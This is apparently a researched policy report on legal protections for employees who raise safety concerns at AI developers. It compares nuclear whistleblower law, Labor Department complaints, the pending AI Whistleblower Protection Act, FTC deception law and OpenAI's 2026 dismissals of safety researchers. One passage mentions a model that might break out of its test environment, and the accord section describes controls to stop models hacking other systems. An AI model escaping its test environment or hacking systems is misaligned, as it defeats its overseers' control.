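The order covers congressional requests to companies, while the contractor statutes protect individual employees who volunteer information to a member of Congress. A president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, so an engineer who tells a senator about a dangerous model keeps whatever protection the statutes provide. The company has less protection. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, pointed out that whistleblower law does not stop the government from punishing a contractor for answering a congressional request. She also called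 the order clearly unconstitutional, and a court may eventually have to decide whether it is.

S. 4631 may do little to change this. It would make a contractor a protected individual, but most remedies in the existing statutes are orders to a contractor about how to treat someone else. A company punished by the government would have trouble using those remedies against the agency that is supposed to enforce them.

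Employees may not distinguish the company's risk from their own. If their employer could lose its federal business over a letter to Congress, they have good reason to expect an angry response if a senator quotes internal test results. A manager who wants to avoid trouble with the White House also has a new reason to find out who has been talking. The order might discourage protected reports even though it forbids none of them.

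### How much pressure can a customer apply?

The government's simplest remedy is to end the contract. Federal contracts normally let it do so whenever that is in its interest, without proving a breach. If it can prove a breach, it can terminate for cause and may recover some of its costs. Under the GSA's clause, it can also suspend use of a model at any time.

How much this would hurt a developer depends on the size of the contract. The full $200 million in OpenAI's 2025 agreement would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. That is 20,000 times California's maximum fine for retaliation but less than a seventh of the EU's maximum fine for a company of that size. Under some agreements, the government has even less to withhold. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1.

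Losing the government as a customer can cost a company more than the value of the contract, because other buyers may stop buying too. But a frontier developer with more than a hundred million private users could survive without federal sales, unlike a company that exists to run an Energy Department site.

Debarment bars a company from new contracts across the executive branch, usually for up to three years. An agency can also suspend a company during an investigation or court case. Officials must decide whether the company is responsible enough to do business with, and they may not debar it simply to punish it. A record of retaliating against people who reported fraud or danger could be relevant evidence, although a single disputed dismissal probably would not be enough.

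An agency can also use the threat of debarment to get something much like an NRC confirmatory order. It can accept an administrative agreement instead of excluding the company. In the agreement, the company promises specific reforms for a few years, often under an independent monitor. For an AI developer, these could be the same measures as in a speak-up term. If the company breaks the agreement, the agency can reconsider debarment. This seems to be the government buyer's most promising power for changing a workplace, because it combines binding promises with a penalty that covers the company's entire federal business.

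A contract requirement may be hard to enforce if the government needs the company. Only a few developers make the most capable models, and an agency that has built its work around one of them can't replace it quickly. Even if a company is debarred, its existing contracts usually continue, and an agency can make exceptions for compelling reasons. The Energy Department kept Bechtel at Hanford despite what happened there, at least partly because changing contractors in the middle of a complicated project would have caused more delay.

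The government could reduce this dependence by buying from several developers and avoiding long commitments. If an agency must choose each year whether to renew a contract, it also has a regular occasion to check how the supplier treats its staff. These checks would provide some of the continuing oversight that nuclear licensing does, as long as the company wants the government's business.

A government that is less dependent on its suppliers is also freer to use its buying power for political ends. Critics raised this problem with the GSA's clause, which still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could use those words to reject a company over content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought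 the final wording left less room for political use than earlier drafts, but that an official could still use it to pressure a supplier.

In early 2026, the Defense Department used its power as a customer to try to weaken Anthropic's restrictions on dangerous uses of its models. The company refused to drop its limits on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

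An administration might likewise enforce a speak-up term strictly against a developer it disliked and ignore complaints about one it favored. It could even treat employees' objections to a military project as a sign that the supplier was unreliable, which would give managers a reason to keep those employees quiet. A term with fixed deadlines, published survey results and an outside reviewer would leave officials less room to do this. But no term can make the government enforce it, so employees would still need a right to bring their own claims and have them heard by an authority that isn't also trying to buy the product.

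## What does a Labor Department complaint give an AI employee?

A Labor Department complaint lets workers bring their own claims to an authority that isn't trying to buy the employer's product. Nuclear workers have had this right since 1978. AI employees have it only if their report falls under one of about 25 federal laws, none of which Congress wrote for AI. A bill to create a complaint right specifically for AI employees has been before Congress since May 2025.

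### How a nuclear worker's complaint works

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, reproduced in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, bans much the same retaliation as the NRC's rule, but under Section 211 the worker starts the case and receives the remedy. The worker has 180 days to file with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates these complaints. The limit was 30 days before 1992, according to the amendment notes published by govinfo.

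Under the eCFR's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints* (2011), a worker can complain orally, in any language, or have someone else file. The filing deadline may not apply if the employer failed to post the required notice about workers' rights. But the employer gets a copy of the complaint, so the worker cannot stay anonymous. OSHA can protect the names of colleagues who give evidence in confidence.

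Suppose a plant dismisses a technician two weeks after she tells her manager that a valve repair broke NRC rules. OSHA first checks whether she made a protected report, whether the employer knew or suspected it, whether she suffered an adverse action, and whether the circumstances suggest a link between the report and that action. The two-week gap may be enough to suggest a link. The plant has 20 days to respond, and it can stop the investigation at this stage if its evidence is strong enough.

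To win, the technician must show that her report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The report only has to have played some part, so it doesn't matter at this stage if her manager was also annoyed that she kept arriving late. The plant then has to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Records of other technicians it had dismissed for the same lateness would help, but a manager's word that she was about to lose her job probably wouldn't.

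OSHA is supposed to issue its findings within 30 days. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that the plant retaliated, it can order the plant to end the violation, take the technician back, pay her lost wages and other damages, and cover her legal costs.

The Labor Department reads section 211 more broadly than the licensing board did in the TVA case. The department's rule lists intimidation, threats and blacklisting as forms of retaliation. A worker sent home on full pay might therefore have a better chance at the Labor Department, although a court could adopt the board's narrower reading.

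### What happens if the employer objects

Either side has 30 days to object to OSHA's findings and ask for a hearing. If the plant objects, OSHA's whole order is suspended, and the technician stays out of work. An administrative law judge at the Labor Department then hears the evidence from the beginning. If the judge recommends a decision in her favor, the department must issue a preliminary order to reinstate her, but she can't get compensatory damages until there is a final order.

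The losing side can appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board and then to a federal court of appeals, according to PEER's *Whistleblower Provisions in More Than 20 Laws*. Section 211 requires the department to decide the complaint within 90 days. In 2005, Congress gave workers the right to take the case to a federal district court, which considers it afresh, if the department has not issued a final decision within a year.

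The Labor Department also has to notify the NRC of every complaint under section 211. The NRC may not delay action on a serious safety hazard because a retaliation case is pending, or treat a finding of no retaliation as evidence that there is no hazard. If the technician loses because the plant would have dismissed her for lateness anyway, the NRC still has to consider whether the valve is safe.

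This link to a safety regulator would be hard to copy for AI. The Labor Department could decide whether an AI company had punished an engineer for giving a warning, but it lacks the expertise to judge whether the model is dangerous, and there is no AI counterpart to the NRC for it to notify.

### When the Labor Department has to sue

OSHA can order relief itself under most of the laws it enforces. It lists three exceptions, for which the Secretary of Labor has to sue the employer in federal court. The most important is section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which protects private-sector employees who complain about safety at work. The other two concern shipping containers and asbestos in schools.

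Section 11(c) is much weaker than section 211. The worker has 30 days to file and must show that the employer would not have acted "but for" the complaint. The technician would have to prove that, without the complaint, she would have kept her job despite the lateness. Even if OSHA's investigators believe her, the department's lawyers decide whether to sue, as Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* explains. If they decline, section 11(c) gives her no right to sue in federal court herself.

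The table compares these two laws with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report corporate fraud, and with the pending AI bill. It draws on OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024) and the text of the bill.

| | Section 11(c), workplace safety | Section 211, nuclear | Sarbanes-Oxley, corporate fraud | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to file** | 30 days | 180 days | 180 days | Probably 90 days |
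| **Link to the report** | "But for" cause | Contributing factor | Contributing factor | Contributing factor |
| **Who orders relief** | A court, if the department sues | Labor Department | Labor Department | Labor Department |
| **Reinstatement before a hearing** | Only through a court | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Worker can move to federal court** | No | After one year | After 180 days | After 180 days |

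### What an AI employee can use today

Section 11(c) protects AI employees only when they report dangers at work, such as a laboratory robot that could crush a colleague. It probably would not protect an engineer who reported that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that danger is mainly to people outside the company.

Sarbanes-Oxley is more promising for employees of companies with publicly traded shares. It protects employees who report securities fraud, wire fraud and other deception. If a developer told investors that it thoroughly tested every model before release, an employee who said it had skipped the tests might be reporting fraud. But Sarbanes-Oxley gives little protection to an employee who warns of a danger that the company has described honestly.

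Employees of private developers have a harder time using Sarbanes-Oxley. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that the law also protects employees of a public company's contractors, so it might cover employees of a private developer that works for a public company. The developer could argue that the alleged fraud was unrelated to that work.

Other laws may help some employees. An engineer at a company that supplies driving software to carmakers might be able to use the vehicle safety law, which covers part suppliers. The consumer finance law could protect someone who reports that an AI lending product breaks the rules. The criminal antitrust law is not limited to one industry, so it could protect an employee of any developer who reports that it is fixing prices with its rivals. None of these laws was meant for an employee who thinks a new model is too dangerous to release.

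*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had warned the government before the Hugging Face incident that the model might break out of its test environment. The federal contractor statute might have, but complaints under it go to an inspector general rather than the Labor Department.

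OpenAI reportedly dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns. She denies the discrimination.

Under a law like section 211, the timing might have been enough to start an investigation, and OpenAI might have had to prove its explanation by clear and convincing evidence. Without a statute that covers the concerns she raised, a complaint to the Labor Department could fail before anyone examined that explanation.

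### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced S. 1792, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on May 15, 2025. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the House version, H.R. 3460. The Senate bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report either of two things:

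- an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology;
- an "AI violation", meaning a breach of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill would cover both the product engineer and the outside contractor whom California's SB 53 leaves out, and it would not require the danger they report to threaten more than 50 people. Sayidali and colleagues consider the protection for reports of danger the bill's defining feature, because many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal.

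Workers could report to a supervisor, someone else at the company with authority to act, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or Congress. The bill does not expressly require the regulator to be American, so an engineer in San Francisco who told only the European Commission about a dangerous model might have an argument for protection. The bill also lists suspension, threats and harassment as forms of retaliation, which would make it easier for a worker put on paid leave to bring a claim.

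The bill borrows its complaint procedure from AIR21, an aviation safety law. The worker would face the same burden of proof as a nuclear worker, but OSHA could order the worker reinstated before a hearing. If the Labor Department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, says that awards in Labor Department cases are generally modest and smaller than jury awards. The prospect of a jury trial could therefore give a company more reason to settle.

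Relying on AIR21 gives workers only 90 days to file a Labor Department complaint, a drawback that Congress may not have intended. S. 1792 does not set a different deadline for these complaints. The bill allows much more time for lawsuits, with an absolute cutoff ten years after the violation, but a worker can sue only after filing a complaint with the department. An engineer who spent four months negotiating with the company before filing could lose the right to do either. Giving AI workers the 180 days that nuclear workers have would reduce this risk.

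A worker who wins would get reinstatement with full seniority, twice the back pay owed with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. The company could not use an employment contract to take these rights away. An agreement to settle disputes in private arbitration would not stop the worker from filing a complaint or suing.

Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill. In June 2025 the Senate version was in the health, education and labor committee and the House version was in the education and workforce committee, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. A year later, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, since Congress treats the defense bill as must-pass.

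Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. Like the contractor bill, the AI whistleblower protections will lapse unless they become law before this Congress ends.

### What the bill lacks beside the NRC's powers

Under S. 1792, a company would have to pay the worker but would not owe the government a fine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine a company even if the worker has settled or does not want to pursue the case. Under the bill, a settlement could end the matter, and the worker's colleagues might never learn whether the company had done anything wrong.

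Even a doubled award could be small for a large developer. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, roughly half of it in equity. If an engineer with that income were out of work for a year, and exactly half the income was salary, double back pay on the salary alone would be $557,000. If a court also counted the equity, the award would be about $1.1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 12 minutes.

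Other damages and legal fees would add to the cost, and a company might care more about the publicity. But the award depends on what the worker lost, not on the company's size, whether an executive was responsible, or how many colleagues are now afraid to speak.

S. 1792 also gives no one an express power to order changes across a workplace. The Labor Department or a court could grant "any other appropriate remedy with respect to the violation", which might include removing a reprimand from the worker's file or telling staff about the outcome. That phrase would be hard to apply to a survey of the whole company, let alone several years of outside monitoring like that at Millstone. The bill does not require the company to investigate the original warning either.

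### The amendments proposed in July 2026

Gitau and colleagues wrote their proposals for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a research group. They want Congress to pass the bill, preferably with changes.

Their most important proposal would let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $500 million, more than 1,300 times the NRC's maximum for a single-day violation. Fines that large would answer the objection that a rich company can treat retaliation as a minor expense. But they would also give the company a strong reason to fight every case, so the department would need lawyers and investigators who could keep up.

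Individuals could be fined up to $10,000, and managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison for up to a year. The maximum would rise to five years if the manager used or threatened violence, or if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger. The bill is largely meant to protect reports of such dangers, so the higher maximum could apply in many cases. Gitau and colleagues expect the criminal penalties to serve mainly as a deterrent and rarely lead to prosecutions.

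Gitau and colleagues also propose deleting the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill. They argue that it would require a worker to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, while the company could point to any response, however superficial. The phrase may also create a worse problem. When an engineer first tells a manager about a danger, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so on a literal reading there is no violation to report. The bill protects workers who are reasonably mistaken about what counts as a violation, but protection for a first warning should not depend on that. Deleting the phrase would fix the problem.

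The proposal would also extend the bill to outside evaluators. A researcher at an independent testing organization may have access to a developer's unreleased model without working for the developer or being paid by it. S. 1792 covers only people whom the employer pays, so it might not protect that researcher from the developer's retaliation. The proposed wording would cover anyone who has access, under a written agreement, to a private model or to safety information about it.

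Experience with Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that gaps like this matter. In 2010 Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who both helped write that law, complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of those workers lost because they worked for a public company's private subsidiary. Congress then extended the law to subsidiaries. The figure is old and comes from a different law, but it shows how many people can file complaints under a new system and get nothing because of a definition.

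Other amendments deal with pressures that are especially strong at AI companies:

- **Equity:** back pay would expressly include shares and similar compensation. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI.
- **Visas:** workers whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer could get work authorization and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while their case continued.
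- **Timing:** the law would presume retaliation if the company acted against someone within 90 days of a report, but the company could rebut this.
- **Contracts:** companies could not use confidentiality agreements or other means to discourage protected reports, even if they never enforced them.
- **Court orders:** a court could step in before the case ended if there was reasonable cause to believe that the company had retaliated.
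- **Public warnings:** workers could go public if other channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent.

An employee who expects to lose their job could abuse the 90-day presumption by filing a report first. Nuclear managers already complained that they were reluctant to discipline anyone who had raised a concern. But the presumption would change less than it seems to, because close timing can already support a worker's case and the employer already faces a demanding standard of proof.

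Of the amendments, the ban on discouraging reports may help the rest of the workforce most, because the government could act on a contract that silenced everyone before the company had punished anyone. But none of the amendments would require a company to survey its staff, answer their concerns or accept a monitor. Even if Congress adopted them all, the law would carry much harsher penalties for retaliation than the NRC imposes but still could not do what the NRC did at Point Beach.

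### Is the bill too broad?

Fisher Phillips warns employers that the bill would apply to almost any AI system and could cover every company that uses AI tools, not just AI developers. It expects complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, inadequate safeguards and other "subjective concerns".

The firm is right that the bill is broad. It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays a person for work, and an AI violation can occur during the mere use of AI. A hospital clerk could rely on the bill to report that billing software overcharges the government. The bill exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors, but this exception becomes harder to apply as companies put AI into nearly all their software.

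The objection about subjective concerns is weaker, because the worker needs a reasonable belief and any danger must meet the same "substantial and specific" test as in the contractor statute. An employee who simply dislikes a product would probably not qualify.

Congress could limit the bill to frontier developers and their contractors and evaluators. That would reassure most employers but exclude people at other companies who discover a danger while using a model. It might be better to keep the ban on retaliation broad and apply the largest penalties only to frontier developers. The number of complaints would still be a problem, because the same small staff would have to handle them.

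### Can the Labor Department handle the cases?

OSHA docketed 3,352 whistleblower complaints in 2025, about 11% more than its annual average from 2018 through 2023, according to Conn Maciel Carey, another law firm that advises employers. The whistleblower program's full-time staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, or about 29 new complaints that year for each employee, and not all of those employees are investigators. These figures do not show how many workers won or how long they waited, but a staff with that workload seems unlikely to routinely finish contested investigations in 30 days.

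The Labor Department's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would divide the program. OSHA would keep 76 employees to handle complaints under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, and 38 would move to a new Office of Civil Rights, which would take over the other 24 laws. About 30% of complaints fall under those 24 laws, so a third of the staff is a reasonable share. The proposal would not solve the overall staff shortage, and it would also cut OSHA's budget by $49.6 million.

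Complaints under S. 1792 would presumably go to the new office. Its staff would also enforce civil rights laws and rules on employing veterans and disabled people, so they might have little time to learn how AI companies work. Conn Maciel Carey notes that the department has not explained who would investigate a complaint that falls under both the workplace safety law and another statute. An engineer who reported a dangerous laboratory robot and a flaw in the model controlling it could file such a complaint.

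Delay would hurt some AI employees more than others. A senior researcher with savings and a good lawyer could wait 180 days and then go to court. A contract tester who needed the next assignment might have to accept a small settlement long before that, and an employee on a visa might have to leave the country. Reinstatement before a hearing is the bill's most valuable provision for them, but it helps only if an investigator gets to their case in time.

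## Can the developers' own promises be enforced?

An engineer whose warning isn't covered by the laws the Labor Department enforces may still have a written promise from her employer. Several frontier developers say they do not punish staff for raising safety concerns. Breaking such a promise isn't automatically illegal, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act when a company's public statements mislead consumers.

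### What the companies promise

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) makes the most detailed of these promises. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, so it includes the outside model testers whom California's SB 53 leaves out. It bans retaliation for raising good-faith concerns about misconduct or AI safety, even if the company has broken no law. Retaliation includes cutting someone's responsibilities or deliberately isolating them. Staff may also report to an outside authority without telling the company.

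OpenAI's response depends on the type of report. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team instead reviews whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. This review is "not considered a formal investigation" and has no deadline. If an engineer reported that a test was inadequate, the company could keep its promise by confirming that the executive who approved the test had already heard the objection.

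The policy also treats unauthorized disclosure to outsiders, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. When it published the latest version in January, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements forbid revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. The two may be hard to separate in practice, because a safety warning without internal data is easy to dismiss.

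AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Anthropic describes three channels for its employees: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It published its rules on reporting such violations in December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). A month earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's survey *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI answered that it had a policy but kept it private.

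### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 is a promise about models. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and the signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company commits to four steps:

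- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the control teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

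The accord does not mention employees who raise concerns. An engineer on a control team might be able to get a warning to the board committee, but a colleague on a product team would have no such route. The auditors could ask staff whether they feel free to report problems, although their task under the accord is only to assess the controls.

It also specifies no penalty or enforcer. President Trump called it "morally binding". He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors but left out the FTC, as Duball pointed out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Former FTC chair Lina Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

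The White House has since created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority and whose four leaders include the current FTC chair, Andrew Ferguson (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. One of its working groups deals with the accord, but the first official meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The administration may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*), which could adopt a speak-up standard for its members.

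### When a broken promise is deception

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a 1983 policy statement, the FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

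The FTC has used this law for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It has also used it against American companies that falsely claimed to comply with voluntary programs for transferring personal data from Europe. Companies didn't have to join these programs, but any claim to comply had to be true. The same reasoning could apply to the White House accord. If a developer falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its safety controls, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive.

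A promise not to retaliate is harder to enforce this way because it is mainly addressed to workers. Suppose a developer publishes such a promise, then dismisses an engineer for reporting that it skipped a safety test. The FTC would normally have to show that the promise was likely to mislead people choosing an AI product, and most people who pay for a chatbot have probably never read the company's whistleblowing policy.

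The FTC could argue that these promises are material. It presumes that express claims are, although a company can rebut that presumption. OpenAI also introduced its policy by calling rigorous debate essential to making AI safe. A hospital choosing a model could reasonably take that as a reason to trust the company's products.

The agency has sometimes protected workers as well. In 2017 Uber agreed to pay $20 million to settle charges that it had exaggerated how much its drivers could earn. In 2021 Amazon agreed to pay $61.7 million over tips it had allegedly withheld from delivery drivers. An engineer who accepted a job partly because of a no-retaliation promise could argue that the company misled her too. But the Uber and Amazon cases concerned the pay of independent drivers, and the FTC appears never to have brought a case over a promise not to retaliate.

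A false claim about the product would be much easier to challenge in court. If the developer had told customers that it tested every model before release, the engineer's report would be evidence that the claim was false. State officials can bring similar cases. On October 14, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. California also bans false statements about catastrophic risk. None of these cases would directly punish the company for firing the engineer.

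Investors may rely on a company's promises too. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and securities law penalizes material false statements in a prospectus. A worker could also sue for breach of contract, but employers often word their policies so that they don't form a contract.

### What an FTC order could require

The FTC settles many deception cases through consent orders, in which a company accepts binding terms, usually without admitting that it broke the law. The orders generally last 20 years. In privacy and data security cases, they often require a compliance program, staff training, and an assessment by an outside expert every two years.

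The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates an FTC order issued over that claim. The maximum it set in 2025 is $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. A developer that ignored one requirement of an order for a year could owe about $19.4 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue brings in in less than three and a half hours.

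Penalties can be much larger when a violation affects many consumers. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. It also had to set up an independent privacy committee of its board, and its chief executive had to certify regularly that the company was complying. The FTC can therefore change how a company is run even when it has no license to revoke.

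The Facebook case is also a warning about outside assessments. Under the 2012 order, an accounting firm judged the company's privacy controls effective for a period that ended in early 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained its users' data without their permission.

| | NRC order at Point Beach | Typical FTC consent order on privacy or security |
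|---|---|---|
| **What leads to it** | Apparent retaliation against a worker | A practice that misled or harmed consumers |
| **How long it lasts** | Most deadlines fell within two years | Usually 20 years |
| **Who checks compliance** | The NRC | An outside assessor and the FTC |
| **Maximum penalty for a breach** | Now $372,240 per violation per day, with the license also at risk | $53,088 per violation, or per day if it continues |
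| **Changes in the workplace** | Manager training, focus groups and a staff survey | Staff training; other changes if they relate to the violation |

An FTC order can do more than ban the false claim, as long as its terms are reasonably related to the violation. Suppose a developer lied about its safety tests after managers had silenced the staff who objected. The FTC could argue that a protected reporting channel, outside review of dismissals and regular staff surveys would help prevent another false claim. If the developer had retaliated against staff but made no misleading claim, the FTC would have little basis for demanding these measures.

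The terms would also have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to have a reasonable data security program, because it found the order too vague to enforce. An order to maintain a healthy speak-up culture might fail for the same reason.

The FTC can also end an order early. In December 2025 it canceled its order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, about a year after finalizing it. A 20-year order protects workers for its full term only if later commissioners still support it.

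### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the safety of their products (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson told CBS News that the agency wanted information about possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

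*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC's subpoenas to AI companies are more than 50 pages each and ask for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

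The items reported so far do not include speak-up policies. But the request for documents on safeguards could turn up warnings from employees, which investigators could compare with what the company was telling customers at the time. Investigators could also ask executives under oath how they responded to the warnings. This evidence would help the FTC prove deception about a model's safety, and it might give the agency a reason to include workplace changes in a settlement.

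### Would companies promise less?

Deception law may put more pressure on the companies that are most open, since a company can easily avoid breaking a promise by not making it. OpenAI's policy contains specific claims that an investigator could check, such as that the company cannot use the metadata of an anonymous report to identify the sender. If xAI still keeps its policy private, the FTC has far less to check, because a policy that consumers have never seen cannot mislead them.

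Anthropic already keeps its legal duties separate from its voluntary commitments. It wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other rules, while its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. This separation lets the company promise more than regulators require. If every sentence of the voluntary policy could lead to a penalty, Anthropic's lawyers would have good reason to make it shorter and vaguer.

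Speak-up policies show little sign of this yet. OpenAI expanded its policy in the same month that SB 53 took effect, and developers still need to recruit researchers who care about safety. But companies seem more comfortable with promises than with legal duties. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

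Congress could reduce the incentive to promise less by requiring every frontier developer to publish a speak-up policy with minimum terms, such as who the policy covers, how quickly the company must respond, and a ban on retaliation. In September, two Democratic and two Republican senators proposed having the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for some AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). If Congress added speak-up policies to such a bill and made a breach of the minimum terms a violation in itself, the FTC would no longer have to show that a broken promise had misled consumers. Deception law would still apply to anything companies promised beyond the minimum.

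## What could each authority do about the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI?

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, but they say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety. No outside body appears to have tested either account, so any authority that wanted to protect the remaining staff would have had to act before it knew who was right.

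### What each side says

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to audit the incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR.

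Wang says the company gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports her account that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. She says that when she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni was working on ways to keep advanced models monitorable, so that people can still check what the models are doing. In a joint letter published on October 8, the three say that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information.

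On October 9, OpenAI announced that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the hack. It has not disclosed what information was involved. It may have good reasons, since describing a leaked secret can spread it further.

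Later reports included facts that could help either side. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The company also had recent cause to worry about secrecy, since the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room (Free Press Journal (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*).

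But many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy. OpenAI had also let METR and Redwood in for six days after the hack, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). The company had therefore approved some contact with both groups, and it is unclear whether the researchers went beyond what it had approved.

According to the letter, communications about the dismissals have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". This would be a chilling effect, but the evidence comes from people who have left the company and have a stake in the dispute.

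### Inquiries since October

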